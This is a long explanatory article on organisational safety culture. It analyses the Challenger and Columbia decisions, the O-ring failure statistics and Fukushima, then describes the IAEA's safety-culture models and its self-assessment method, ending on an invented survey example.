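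Boisjoly explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. The primary ring would take longer to seal, and as the joint opened, the secondary ring might lose contact. Thiokol was confident that the secondary ring could seal in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but gave it only a slight chance after 0.33 seconds. Boisjoly pointed to the flight of January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and the grease behind them had turned "jet black". When someone objected that there had also been blow-by at 75°F, he replied that the colder flight had had far more of it. NASA staff asked him to quantify his concern, but he could not.

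Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F. This was simply the coldest temperature on any earlier flight, the limit of what the engineers called their experience base. Thiokol was now arguing against a launch on the basis of past experience, which reviewers had used for two years to justify accepting erosion.

Mulloy did not accept the argument. He thought the data gave no new reason to doubt the primary ring, and two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint, suggested that it would seal. NASA had a minimum air temperature for launching (31°F, according to Mulloy's testimony to the Presidential Commission) but no temperature limit for the joints. Mulloy objected to creating one on the eve of a launch and said it might force them to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the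 recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

Witnesses disagreed about who had prompted the break. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The break lasted half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers settled on two reasons to fly: a primary ring could still seal after losing far more rubber than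 any field-joint ring had yet lost, and the secondary ring would be in position if the primary ring did not seal. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund told the Presidential Commission why he had changed his mind. At earlier reviews, Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its motor was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not prove it. In his fax, Kilminster called the temperature data "not conclusive". Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, but this time they were treated as a reason to launch.

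The new standard was also impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the six field joints held the next morning. A proof that every joint would fail in the cold would therefore have been wrong. The engineers could honestly claim only that the cold made failure more likely, by an amount they did not know.

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, late that night, but they talked about the ships that would recover the boosters and did not mention the seals. In the morning an ice crew measured a surface temperature of about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster, near the joint that later failed. They did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

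### The flights left off the chart

Engineers had inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights; the other pair sank at sea. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The 53°F and 75°F flights had two damaged rings each and the others had one, so these seven flights alone show no trend. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) found that this comparison was mistaken because it left out the 16 flights with no damage, all of which took place at 66°F or warmer. Cherry reprints their opening argument in *Challenger*.

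With those flights included, all four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20), or about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen with knowledge of the data.

Logistic regression makes fuller use of the same record by fitting a curve for how the chance of damage changes with temperature. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, refitted the data using the six primary field-joint rings on each flight. If *p* is the chance that a given ring shows damage and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is

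ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12%. The equation gives each ring a 5% chance of damage at 70°F and a 26% chance at 53°F. At 31°F, the temperature the Commission listed for the Challenger's joints, the right-hand side is 1.50, which gives an 82% chance, or about five damaged rings out of six. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* also reports 82%, but it reports 99% using another version of the data.

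These figures are uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the record. Simonoff's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval at 31°F of about 16% to 99%, though even the low end is three times the chance at 70°F. Leaving out one flight, the October 1985 launch at 75°F, raises the estimate at 31°F to 96%. The Commission thought damage almost certain below 65°F, but that is too strong a conclusion from four flights. On the fitted curve, the chance of any damage at 63°F is slightly under half.

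The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) also accounts for the leak-check pressure. It finds that pressure had no clear effect on the field joints once temperature is included, although the Commission had blamed the higher pressure for much of their damage. It estimates a 95% chance of erosion in each field joint at 31°F, with a 90% interval from about 50% to 100%. Blow-by accompanied erosion in 29% of past cases, so the chance of both was about 28% per joint. If the six joints behaved independently, as the analysis assumed, the chance that at least one would have both erosion and blow-by was about 86%.

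Damage to a primary ring would not necessarily have destroyed the shuttle. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. These estimates depend heavily on how well the secondary ring would have worked, and there was little data on that. But even a rough comparison is useful, because waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA little harm.

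A better chart may not have changed the decision. Dalal and his colleagues wrote that the plot of damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. According to Simonoff, two Thiokol employees made his version of the comparison only afterwards, to illustrate the reasoning, and the charts faxed that night were even less informative. Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' charts in a 1997 book. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misunderstood their argument, which was about blow-by in the cold, and had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures in his own chart. Boisjoly had also testified that he had been trying to get more data on cold rings since October. Boisjoly's complaint seems fair, because the engineers reached the right conclusion and their managers at first endorsed it.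 Still, the sixteen undamaged flights would have given the engineers a good answer to the person who brought up the launch at 75°F.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman reported NASA staff's estimates of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lower rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

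Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. Solid-fuel rockets had a longer record, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors and for special care, Feynman thought a failure rate slightly better than 1 in 100 might be possible. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

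Feynman also attacked the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials treated the rest as a margin. He compared this to a bridge where an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. The formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered measurements, some of them twice the predicted value.

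Later evidence supports the engineers' estimate. A 1995 risk study put the median chance of a critical failure at 1 in 145 per mission, according to the National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy*. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two would be 39% if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

### Following the rules or taking a gamble

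According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission charged that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Many people went further and concluded that NASA had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to its schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct of this kind. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), instead describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years. Engineers officially recorded a sign of danger, studied it and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the accepted damage became the starting point for the next review. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance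 of results that originally counted as signs of danger. In her account, the people involved were following NASA's rules, and they came to accept the problem through the reviews that should have caught it.

Vaughan also explained why nobody broke the sequence. Warnings arrived one at a time, interspersed with good news such as a run of undamaged flights. Senior managers saw only summaries. Everyone had come to regard their tight budgets and schedules as normal, so production pressure affected their judgement without anyone deciding to trade safety for time.

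Much of the evidence supports her. Signed documents record the decisions of 1984 and 1985 and the technical reasons for them, which would be unlikely if the people involved were hiding wrongdoing. The Commission accepted that the launch had gone through the prescribed reviews. NASA had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay for a reason they accepted. A manager who expected the shuttle to explode would also have had nothing to gain by launching it.

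But managers did not always follow the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and Marshall did not do so. The 1983 waiver bypassed the formal control board, although the board's members signed it. Not everyone gradually came to see the damage as normal, either. When a commissioner asked Ebeling whether the growing tolerance of erosion had left him feeling betrayed, he said he was sorry to hear the question and answered yes. He had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors, but said he had told "not the right people". Boisjoly resented press reports that made the engineers look divided, and testified that nobody in the room in Utah had made "one positive statement for launch".

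The teleconference also shows outside pressure most clearly. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", and Boisjoly's memos show that he had worried since July about losing the contract. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but Lund said they had changed what he thought he had to prove. Vaughan's account seems right about the years before January 1986. But on the last night the engineers saw the danger, and their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

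### Columbia

Boisjoly thought little had changed after the accident, and argued in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had properly re-examined how it judged risk. NASA redesigned the joint, and no field joint failed again. It also had outsiders look at other parts of the shuttle, and in 1988 it invited the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell to study some of them. She chose the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return because, as she recalls in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about them.

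On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and knocked a hole in the front edge of the shuttle's left wing. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam.

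The original specification required that the tank shed no debris, but the board found that foam had come off on about 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Over the years NASA came to treat foam strikes as a matter for maintenance between flights. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and managers let the next shuttle fly before anyone had finished studying the strike. They were also trying to meet a fixed February 2004 deadline for a section of the International Space Station.

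While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had 17 years earlier. NASA's contractor estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times bigger than the objects the model had been tested on.

Sally Ride served on both the Challenger and Columbia investigations and saw similarities between the accidents. Columbia strengthens Vaughan's argument because it involved a different component and mostly different people, and happened after NASA had promised to reform. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because Vaughan advised the Columbia board and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents. NASA's response included a survey of its own culture.

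### Hindsight and the faults that did no harm

Documents from before the Challenger accident show that Thiokol and NASA knew about the damage, and opposing witnesses agreed on most of what people said during the teleconference. The investigators had more trouble establishing what officials would have done if they had known of the engineers' objections. Several swore that they would have stopped the launch, but they said so after seven people had died. Headquarters had also seen the history of the damage in August and let the shuttle keep flying.

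Hindsight also makes the warnings stand out more than they did at the time. By 2003, according to the Columbia board, NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. NASA could never have launched if it had treated every waiver as an emergency, and nearly all of these items flew without harm. After an accident, investigators can work back from the part that failed, which managers would have had to pick out of thousands beforehand.

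Feynman's appendix describes a rare case in which the same habit did not lead to disaster. He found that NASA had loosened its rules for the main engines much as it had for the boosters. Turbine blades had developed cracks, which US aviation regulators would have counted as failures, but NASA decided to count only a blade that broke. By that definition, no engine had failed. Engineers kept replacing cracked blades and working on a better design, and in 30 years of flights no main engine destroyed a shuttle. The Air Force's Titan rocket, on which Thiokol had based its joint, is another case. In ground tests, hot gas often reached its O-rings through the putty, yet more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure.

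The engines may have been safer because engineers understood the cracks better, or NASA may just have been lucky. To find out how dangerous it is to accept such faults, someone would have to record each one when managers accept it, before anyone knows the outcome, and then count how many lead to an accident.

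## The International Atomic Energy Agency's description of a strong safety culture

A manager who wants to catch habits like NASA's before an accident has to know what to look for. The IAEA wrote in 2002 that it had first defined safety culture, then worked on how to assess and improve it, and only later on what a culture is. So it wrote its first checklists before it had much of a theory of culture.

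### Duties and visible signs

INSAG-4, a 1991 report by the IAEA's advisory group, turns the group's definition of safety culture into duties at three levels. Governments and company boards set policy. A company's policy should put safety ahead of production when the two conflict, provide enough experienced staff for people to work without undue haste, and create an internal safety unit that reports to senior management. Managers define who is responsible for what, train people and audit the work. They should not base bonuses on output alone, or punish mistakes in a way that makes people hide them. Individuals should have a questioning attitude, work carefully and communicate well. Before starting a task, a worker should ask whether anything about it is unusual, what could go wrong, and what to do if it does.

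INSAG's proposed visible signs include overdue repair orders and the hours that safety equipment has been out of service, both of which an assessor can count. Another sign is what a manager tells staff who are worried because a safety problem has delayed their plant's restart. Such signs are useful but easy to distort. Marshall's tracking system wrongly listed the O-ring problem as closed before the Challenger launch, so a count of open problems would have shown an improvement.

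INSAG deliberately wrote its report as if the good practices were already in place. "Adequate resources are devoted to safety", for example, is a goal phrased as a fact. The IAEA's later lists keep this style, so a manager can easily mistake them for a description of the company.

### Stages of growth and decline

The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) added a three-stage path of development. In the first stage, an organisation follows safety rules because a regulator demands it, and regards them as a nuisance. In the second, managers voluntarily set safety targets but still think that safety reduces production. In the third, everyone is expected to help improve safety, and people see safety and production as dependent on each other. When someone makes a mistake, a first-stage manager blames the person, a second-stage manager adds a procedure and some retraining,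 and a third-stage manager asks how the work was organised. The IAEA acknowledged that one organisation could show signs of all three stages at once.

The 1998 report also warned that the same habit can help or harm safety. In a country where people readily defer to authority, for example, staff may follow the rules closely but may also keep working after conditions become dangerous because nobody has told them to stop.

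Four years later, INSAG wrote the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, known as INSAG-15, for organisations trying to reach the third stage. It covers commitment from the top, the use of procedures, cautious decisions, reporting, challenging unsafe acts, and learning. Each topic ends with questions that are harder to answer with a slogan than questions about policy are. Can staff remember the main points of the company's safety goals? Do people still follow the procedures when maintenance is running late? Do senior managers visibly support the decision when someone stops work for a good safety reason?

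According to INSAG, near misses usually outnumber events with real consequences by at least ten to one. If a plant records six harmful events in a year and only twelve near misses, most of its near misses are probably going unreported. The ratio can mislead, however, because staff can improve it by reporting trivia. INSAG cautioned that indicators of safety culture are hard to measure reliably and should not be given too much weight.

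INSAG-15 also describes how a good organisation gets worse:

1. **Overconfidence:** good results and praise from outside evaluators make people too satisfied with themselves.
2. **Complacency:** minor events begin, self-assessments are poor, and managers put off improvements.
3. **Denial:** more serious events occur, but managers treat each as an isolated case and reject the findings of their own auditors.
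4. **Danger:** potentially severe events occur, managers dismiss their critics as biased, and oversight bodies are often afraid to speak up.
5. **Collapse:** the problems are obvious to everyone, and the managers usually have to be replaced.

INSAG wanted organisations to recognise the decline no later than early in the third stage. That is difficult because overconfident plants, like safe ones, have good results and good reviews.

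### Five characteristics and 37 attributes

The IAEA then put its description into two safety guides, GS-G-3.1 (2006) and GS-G-3.5 (2009), which recommend ways to meet its requirements. Kubanova (2023), in *IAEA Approach to Safety Culture*, sets out the guides' five characteristics of a strong safety culture: everyone recognises safety as a value, leadership for safety is clear, people know what they are accountable for, every activity takes safety into account, and safety is learning-driven. These characteristics are divided into 37 attributes, some much easier for an outsider to check than others. For example, "Housekeeping is good" and "Trust permeates the organization" both belong to the integration of safety into all activities. An inspector can judge the first by walking round the plant, but would need much longer to judge the second.

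The five characteristics seem less separate than the guides suggest. Researchers tested them with 290 students, 48 experts in organisational behaviour and 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant. Several attributes did not seem to belong under their characteristic, and a single overall dimension fitted the data better than five. If this holds elsewhere, a gap between a plant's leadership and learning scores may mean less than it appears to, though one plant is limited evidence. *Traits, Characteristics, Principles, Components or Attributes of Safety Culture*, a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats safety culture as having several dimensions and cites questionnaire research in support. It also gives practicality as a reason, which may be the better argument, because a manager can act on slow feedback to people who report problems more easily than on a general instruction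 to improve safety culture.

### Fukushima and the 2016 requirements

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the power grid. The tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup power supplies, and the cores of three reactors melted. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, had earlier run trial calculations that predicted flooding on a similar scale. It was still studying the risk in 2011 and had taken no extra precautions.

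The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident traced much of this to a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Operators held this belief, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. In Schein's terms it was a basic assumption, and it made each group's inaction look reasonable to the others. There seemed to be no reason to pay for a higher sea wall, or to order one, at a plant that was already considered safe. The IAEA also found that several bodies regulated nuclear safety, and that it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions.

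An assessment of the operator alone might have missed this, since the operator's staff, their inspectors and the ministries all held the same belief. The IAEA concluded that people have to examine how individuals, organisations and technology affect each other, which it calls a systemic approach. INSAG-4 already had a section on governments and regulators, and INSAG's revised account of Chernobyl had found fault with the Soviet regulator. But the 37 attributes mention the regulator mainly as a body with which the operator should have an appropriate relationship, and an operator could have such a relationship while both were wrong about tsunamis.

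The IAEA's *GSR Part 2 Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016) sets requirements for regulators and other authorities as well as operators. *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2023), a draft IAEA guide to meeting those requirements, quotes the main ones. Everyone from senior managers downwards "shall foster a strong safety culture". Senior managers must regularly commission assessments of safety culture and of leadership for safety in their own organisation. The self-assessments must cover every level and function and use recognised experts, and managers must share the results with staff at all levels.

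The IAEA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" in its guides. Even so, its standards bind member states only in operations that the agency assists, and otherwise each country decides whether to adopt them. The requirement to assess safety culture also means that senior managers commission a study of themselves. Independent assessments and the duty to share results reduce that problem, but neither guarantees that managers will act on the findings.

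### The harmonised model

By then, nuclear plants were having trouble complying with sets of guidelines that were similar in intent but different in structure, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The IAEA held workshops in 2016 and 2017 with people from several countries, regulators and industry bodies. These led to *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), which has ten traits divided into 43 attributes. The model was also meant to be easier to translate, to rely less on Western ideas of safety culture, and to suit hospitals and other users of radiation as well as power plants. The IAEA recommended that each industry adapt it.

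Questioning attitude is one of the ten traits. Its four attributes are understanding the special risks of the technology, avoiding complacency, stopping when uncertain, and questioning assumptions. An observer might see a technician halt a job because a valve is not where the drawing shows it, and get advice before going on. In a planning meeting, someone might ask what the team will do if a pump that has never failed before does fail, and the others might take the question seriously. If an observer sees nobody stop or disagree for several weeks, the work may have gone smoothly, or people may have been keeping quiet.

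The attributes of decision-making are a systematic approach, a conservative approach, clear responsibility, and the ability to adapt when no procedure applies. An observer can look for written reasons, a named person who made the decision, and signs that staff consulted experts when something unexpected happened. The conservative approach means establishing that an action is safe before going ahead, "rather than proceeding until proven unsafe". On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers instead treated the launch as safe because it had not been proven unsafe.

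The model closely resembles two American lists. The first is the nine traits of a positive safety culture in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement, which sets out the regulator's expectations but is not a regulation. The second is *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. It combines INPO's earlier terms, which suited company leaders, with the regulator's, which suited inspectors.

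| Harmonised model | US regulator, 2011 | US industry list |
|---|---|---|
| Individual responsibility | Personal accountability | Personal accountability |
| Questioning attitude | Questioning attitude | Questioning attitude |
| Communication | Effective safety communication | Effective safety communication |
| Leader responsibility | Leadership safety values and actions | Leadership safety values and actions |
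| Decision-making | No separate trait | Decision-making |
| Respectful work environment | Respectful work environment | Respectful work environment |
| Continuous learning | Continuous learning | Continuous learning |
| Problem identification and resolution | Problem identification and resolution | Problem identification and resolution |
| Raising concerns | Environment for raising concerns | Environment for raising concerns |
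| Work planning | Work processes | Work processes |

The agreement among the three lists is weaker support than it looks, because they are more like successive drafts than independent findings. The regulator and INPO both helped to develop the harmonised model.

The 2020 model is marked as a working document, not an official publication, but the IAEA has since moved it towards its formal standards. The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), a late draft of the new guide that replaces GS-G-3.1, has a framework of traits and attributes as its appendix. It still refers readers to GS-G-3.5 for nuclear installations, so the older list may stay in use for a while. Compared with the 2023 draft, it adds government bodies to its intended readers and gives a plant's owners their own duty to oversee safety actively and challenge senior managers about it. Under the 2025 draft,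 managers should also document decisions that affect safety so that others can trace them later. The IAEA published the final version, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), in May.

### What the lists can and cannot establish

All these documents record expert consensus, based on accidents and on plants that experienced people considered well run. That experience is useful, particularly on details such as how a bonus scheme can discourage reporting. But the harmonised model, which names ten contributors, cites no data on whether plants with more of its traits have fewer accidents. The IAEA also gave no figures in 1998 when it presented its three stages as a pattern that seemed to emerge from experience.

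Critics object that such a list is an ideal that no accident could prove wrong, a problem it shares with the theory of high-reliability organisations. If a plant that appears to have all ten traits has a serious accident, an investigator will almost certainly find somebody who failed to question an assumption, and conclude that the questioning attitude was missing after all. INSAG-15 comes close to this reasoning when it says that most nuclear accidents and incidents happened because someone failed to take the relevant precautions or to question a decision cautiously enough, which, after an accident, is true of nearly anybody involved.

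An ideal also gives little help when good things conflict. Under the harmonised model, people should follow procedures and also question them, and should place safety above competing goals. In 1998 the IAEA offered "safety is never compromised" as an example of a company value, but it accepted in the same report that organisations must choose which safety issues to deal with first with the resources they have. Most hard decisions are choices of that kind. A list of traits would not have led NASA's managers to pick the O-rings out of all their critical items. Schein, who had worked with power companies and with INPO, complained that each profession and industry had defined safety culture to suit its own goals, which left people confused about what it was.

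The usual reply is that the lists provide a vocabulary for asking questions and were never meant as a theory of accidents. INSAG offered its 1991 questions as an aid to self-examination, not a yes-or-no checklist, and the IAEA said much the same of the harmonised model. The reply has some merit. "A strong safety culture includes a questioning attitude" may be impossible to refute, but "senior managers backed the last three people who stopped work here" can easily be false. INSAG-15 seeks this sort of evidence by asking whether anyone can cite cases of staff seeking advice because they had doubts about safety.

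The reply is weaker once the list becomes a standard. World Nuclear News reported that the IAEA planned to use the harmonised model as "additional normative criteria" in its independent assessments, which means judging organisations against it. A plant that expects this has a reason to produce evidence for each of the 43 attributes, and its staff can easily learn to describe their work in the model's terms without changing how they do it.

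## How a safety culture self-assessment is carried out

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), number 83 in its Safety Reports Series, describes a method in which a trained team of a plant's own staff reads documents, asks questions and watches people work. The team compares what it finds with the IAEA's list of attributes only at the end. This is slower than having managers tick the attributes they think their plant has, but managers would mostly learn what they already believe from such a checklist. The IAEA presents the method as expert opinion, not as a consensus of its member states.

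### Preparing managers, the team and the staff

The procedure has nine steps. The first four are to prepare the organisation, the team and the plan, and then to announce the study. The team then collects the data, analyses it, summarises the findings and reports them. The last step is to act on the findings.

Preparation begins with a workshop where senior managers agree which sites and contractors to include, free staff for the work and plan how they will respond to the results. One of them becomes the study's champion, who supports the team and keeps the other managers informed. The senior managers' commitment matters because they control the budget and are among the people the team will study. If a manager orders the study and then leaves it all to the safety department, everyone else has a good reason not to bother with it.

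The self-assessment team usually has 8 to 12 members from different levels and departments, including at least one specialist in safety culture. Members train in interviewing, observation and analysis before they start, because some, such as reactor engineers, may never have interviewed anyone. The IAEA wants members who have no particular issue to pursue, which reduces bias but may also exclude some of the people who know most about what is wrong. It also recommends adding outsiders for the first few self-assessments.

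The team and the managers then explain the study to staff and unions, promise confidentiality and stress that it is not an audit. Auditors look for unmet requirements, and people who expect an audit tend to become defensive and say little. But if team members see something that could quickly become dangerous, they tell the people involved and the managers at once instead of waiting for the report.

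### Five ways of collecting evidence

A **document review** shows how an organisation presents itself in writing and how it intends to work. The team reads documents such as policies, minutes, accident investigations, lists of overdue repairs and overtime records. The IAEA describes three levels of reading. For accident investigations, the first level is the procedure, which sets out how staff should investigate. The second is the procedure's revision history, which suggests whether anyone has kept it up to date. The third is whether the same accidents keep happening, in which case people may not be learning much from the investigations.

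The guide follows an invented plant, Plant X, through the whole process. Several of the plant's reports to the regulator described fire doors left open. Each time, the plant responded with more coaching and a revised procedure. At this stage, the reviewer records only that the doors kept being left open and that the remedies had not worked, even if they suspect that staff think the doors are unimportant or that managers think the problem can't be solved.

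Documents can be misleading because staff may have written them mainly to satisfy a regulator. They also take a long time to read. In a good review, assessors sample documents from different years, have two people read the important ones, and leave earlier assessments until last so that old findings do not influence new ones.

A **questionnaire** collects the views of many people and lets the team compare groups and track changes over the years. It identifies symptoms but seldom their causes. The IAEA recommends using a professionally tested questionnaire and giving it to all staff, or at least to a random 20% of them. It treats a response rate below 70% as a warning, both for the whole site and for each group. It also advises against colouring scores red or green by a standard cut-off, because some questions matter more than others. For example, a low score for "My department manager corrects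 degraded safety conditions" is more worrying than a low score for "My direct supervisor helps my team to adapt to change".

The Plant X story also shows, apparently by accident, how easy it is to misread a survey. Staff rated the statement "It is common to share operational knowledge" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Maintenance workers and engineers averaged between 4.7 and 5.3, where 5 means "somewhat agree", but the analyst records a consensus among them that people do *not* commonly share key information.

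An analyst who keeps dividing the staff into new groups and accepts any difference that passes the usual significance test can mistake chance for a real difference. When no real difference exists, a comparison still has a one in twenty chance of passing. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A careful team would decide which groups to compare before it saw any answers.

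**Interviews** capture how people reason, what they care about and what they leave out. The preferred form in the 2016 guide is the unstructured interview, which might open with "Tell me about a normal working day" and continue with questions based on the answer. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Safety Culture Self-Assessment for the Regulatory Body* (2019), a later version of the method, describes semi-structured interviews as the most useful. These cover a few topics chosen in advance but leave room for follow-up questions. Semi-structured interviews are probably the better choice for part-time interviewers, because the IAEA describes unstructured interviews as the hardest kind to do well.

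Interviews are not anonymous, and people may see the interviewer as a spy for management. They may also use the time to air an old grievance that few colleagues share. To limit these problems, interviewers don't interview friends or anyone above or below them in their own reporting line. They meet in a neutral room, ask for examples and write down the answers as close to word for word as they can. They ask one thing at a time. "Are supervisors knowledgeable and available?" is a bad question because someone whose supervisor knows a lot but is never there cannot answer it.

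At Plant X, a junior mechanic described reporting a serious and expensive mistake to the plant manager, who was grateful for the prompt report. In another interview, the maintenance manager described telling supervisors to watch for staff who came back late from lunchtime walks and to give repeat offenders a verbal warning. A questionnaire about "management" would not have distinguished between the two managers.

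**Focus groups** show how people talk about safety in front of each other. About 8 to 12 people talk for around two hours while one team member guides the discussion and another takes notes. The IAEA recommends at least three kinds of group: senior managers, front-line staff, and a mixture of levels. People may hide their private views in a group, and a powerful or talkative member can dominate the discussion.

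How people behave in a group discussion can be informative in itself. In one Plant X group, the senior manager began by talking for several minutes about the organisation's approach to safety, then interrupted people to rephrase what they had said. The others watched the manager closely, especially when they wanted to change the subject. In another group, the facilitators asked how the plant had handled an event. The group talked about contractors who had worn their safety harnesses while doing building work at a manager's home. When the facilitators asked for another example, there was a long silence before somebody mentioned an event at a different plant.

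Facilitators get more out of a group if they don't reveal the exact topic beforehand, so that nobody arrives with a prepared position. They need to tolerate silences, and they can also ask everyone to write down their thoughts before each round, which makes people less likely to copy the first speaker.

**Observation** shows what people do but reveals less about why they do it, and people behave differently when someone is watching. Observers also tend to notice what falls within their own speciality, so a radiation expert may miss how a supervisor talks to a new recruit. The team should therefore watch many situations, including nights and weekends, with no more than two observers at a time. Watching people without their knowledge avoids changing their behaviour but raises ethical problems.

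Nuclear plants already use observers to check whether workers follow a procedure, but cultural observers try to understand behaviour before judging it. The IAEA's guide gives the example of a manager who dismisses a safety concern in a meeting. The IAEA advises observers to ask first what prompted the dismissal, how the others in the room reacted, whether it happens often and whether it affected any decision. Many observers would instead mark it down as bad without asking these questions.

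### Why description comes before judgement

The IAEA calls this first stage descriptive analysis, which sets out what the culture is like. The team has to finish and write down this description before it starts normative analysis, which compares the description with a standard, here the IAEA's five characteristics of a strong safety culture.

Teams describe the culture before judging it against a standard, partly because a verdict tends to end the inquiry. An observer who has written "poor leadership" has little reason to find out why a manager dismissed a concern. A team that starts by looking for signs of a questioning attitude, or its absence, may also overlook something the standard doesn't cover, such as a feud between the planners and the mechanics. The IAEA tells teams to keep any theme that does not fit the standard as part of the description.

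The team also analyses the results of each method separately before combining them, so that findings from one method do not influence another. If the questionnaire suggests that people do not trust their managers and the interviewers then ask everyone about trust, they will hear a lot about it, but this will add little to the questionnaire's finding. The agreement would mean much more if the interviewers had not known the result and people had raised the subject themselves. Each reviewer therefore looks for themes alone first, and the reviewers then agree on the themes for that method. The team compares the methods only after this is done.

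Contradictions between methods are often the most useful result. In one of the IAEA's examples, staff give themselves 6.7 out of 7 for following procedures, but the plant's own investigations repeatedly show that staff broke procedures, and people in focus groups complain that some procedures are missing or hard to use. The staff may have answered honestly, because experienced workers may count only the procedures they think are worth following.

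The evidence from the five methods is never completely separate, because the same dozen people use all five and talk to each other throughout. Using different people for each method would make the evidence more independent, but the IAEA wants every team member to learn from trying each one. The IAEA also admits that nobody can observe without preconceptions, and asks team members to alert each other when they start judging too soon.

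### An invented example

In this invented example, a nuclear plant asks its 500 staff to rate this statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): "If I stopped a job because I was unsure it was safe, my managers would back me."

| Group | Staff | Replies | Response rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and supervisors | 65 | 60 | 92% | 6.6 |
| Other day staff | 275 | 240 | 87% | 6.1 |
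| Shift workers | 160 | 100 | 63% | 4.2 |
| Whole site | 500 | 400 | 80% | 5.7 |

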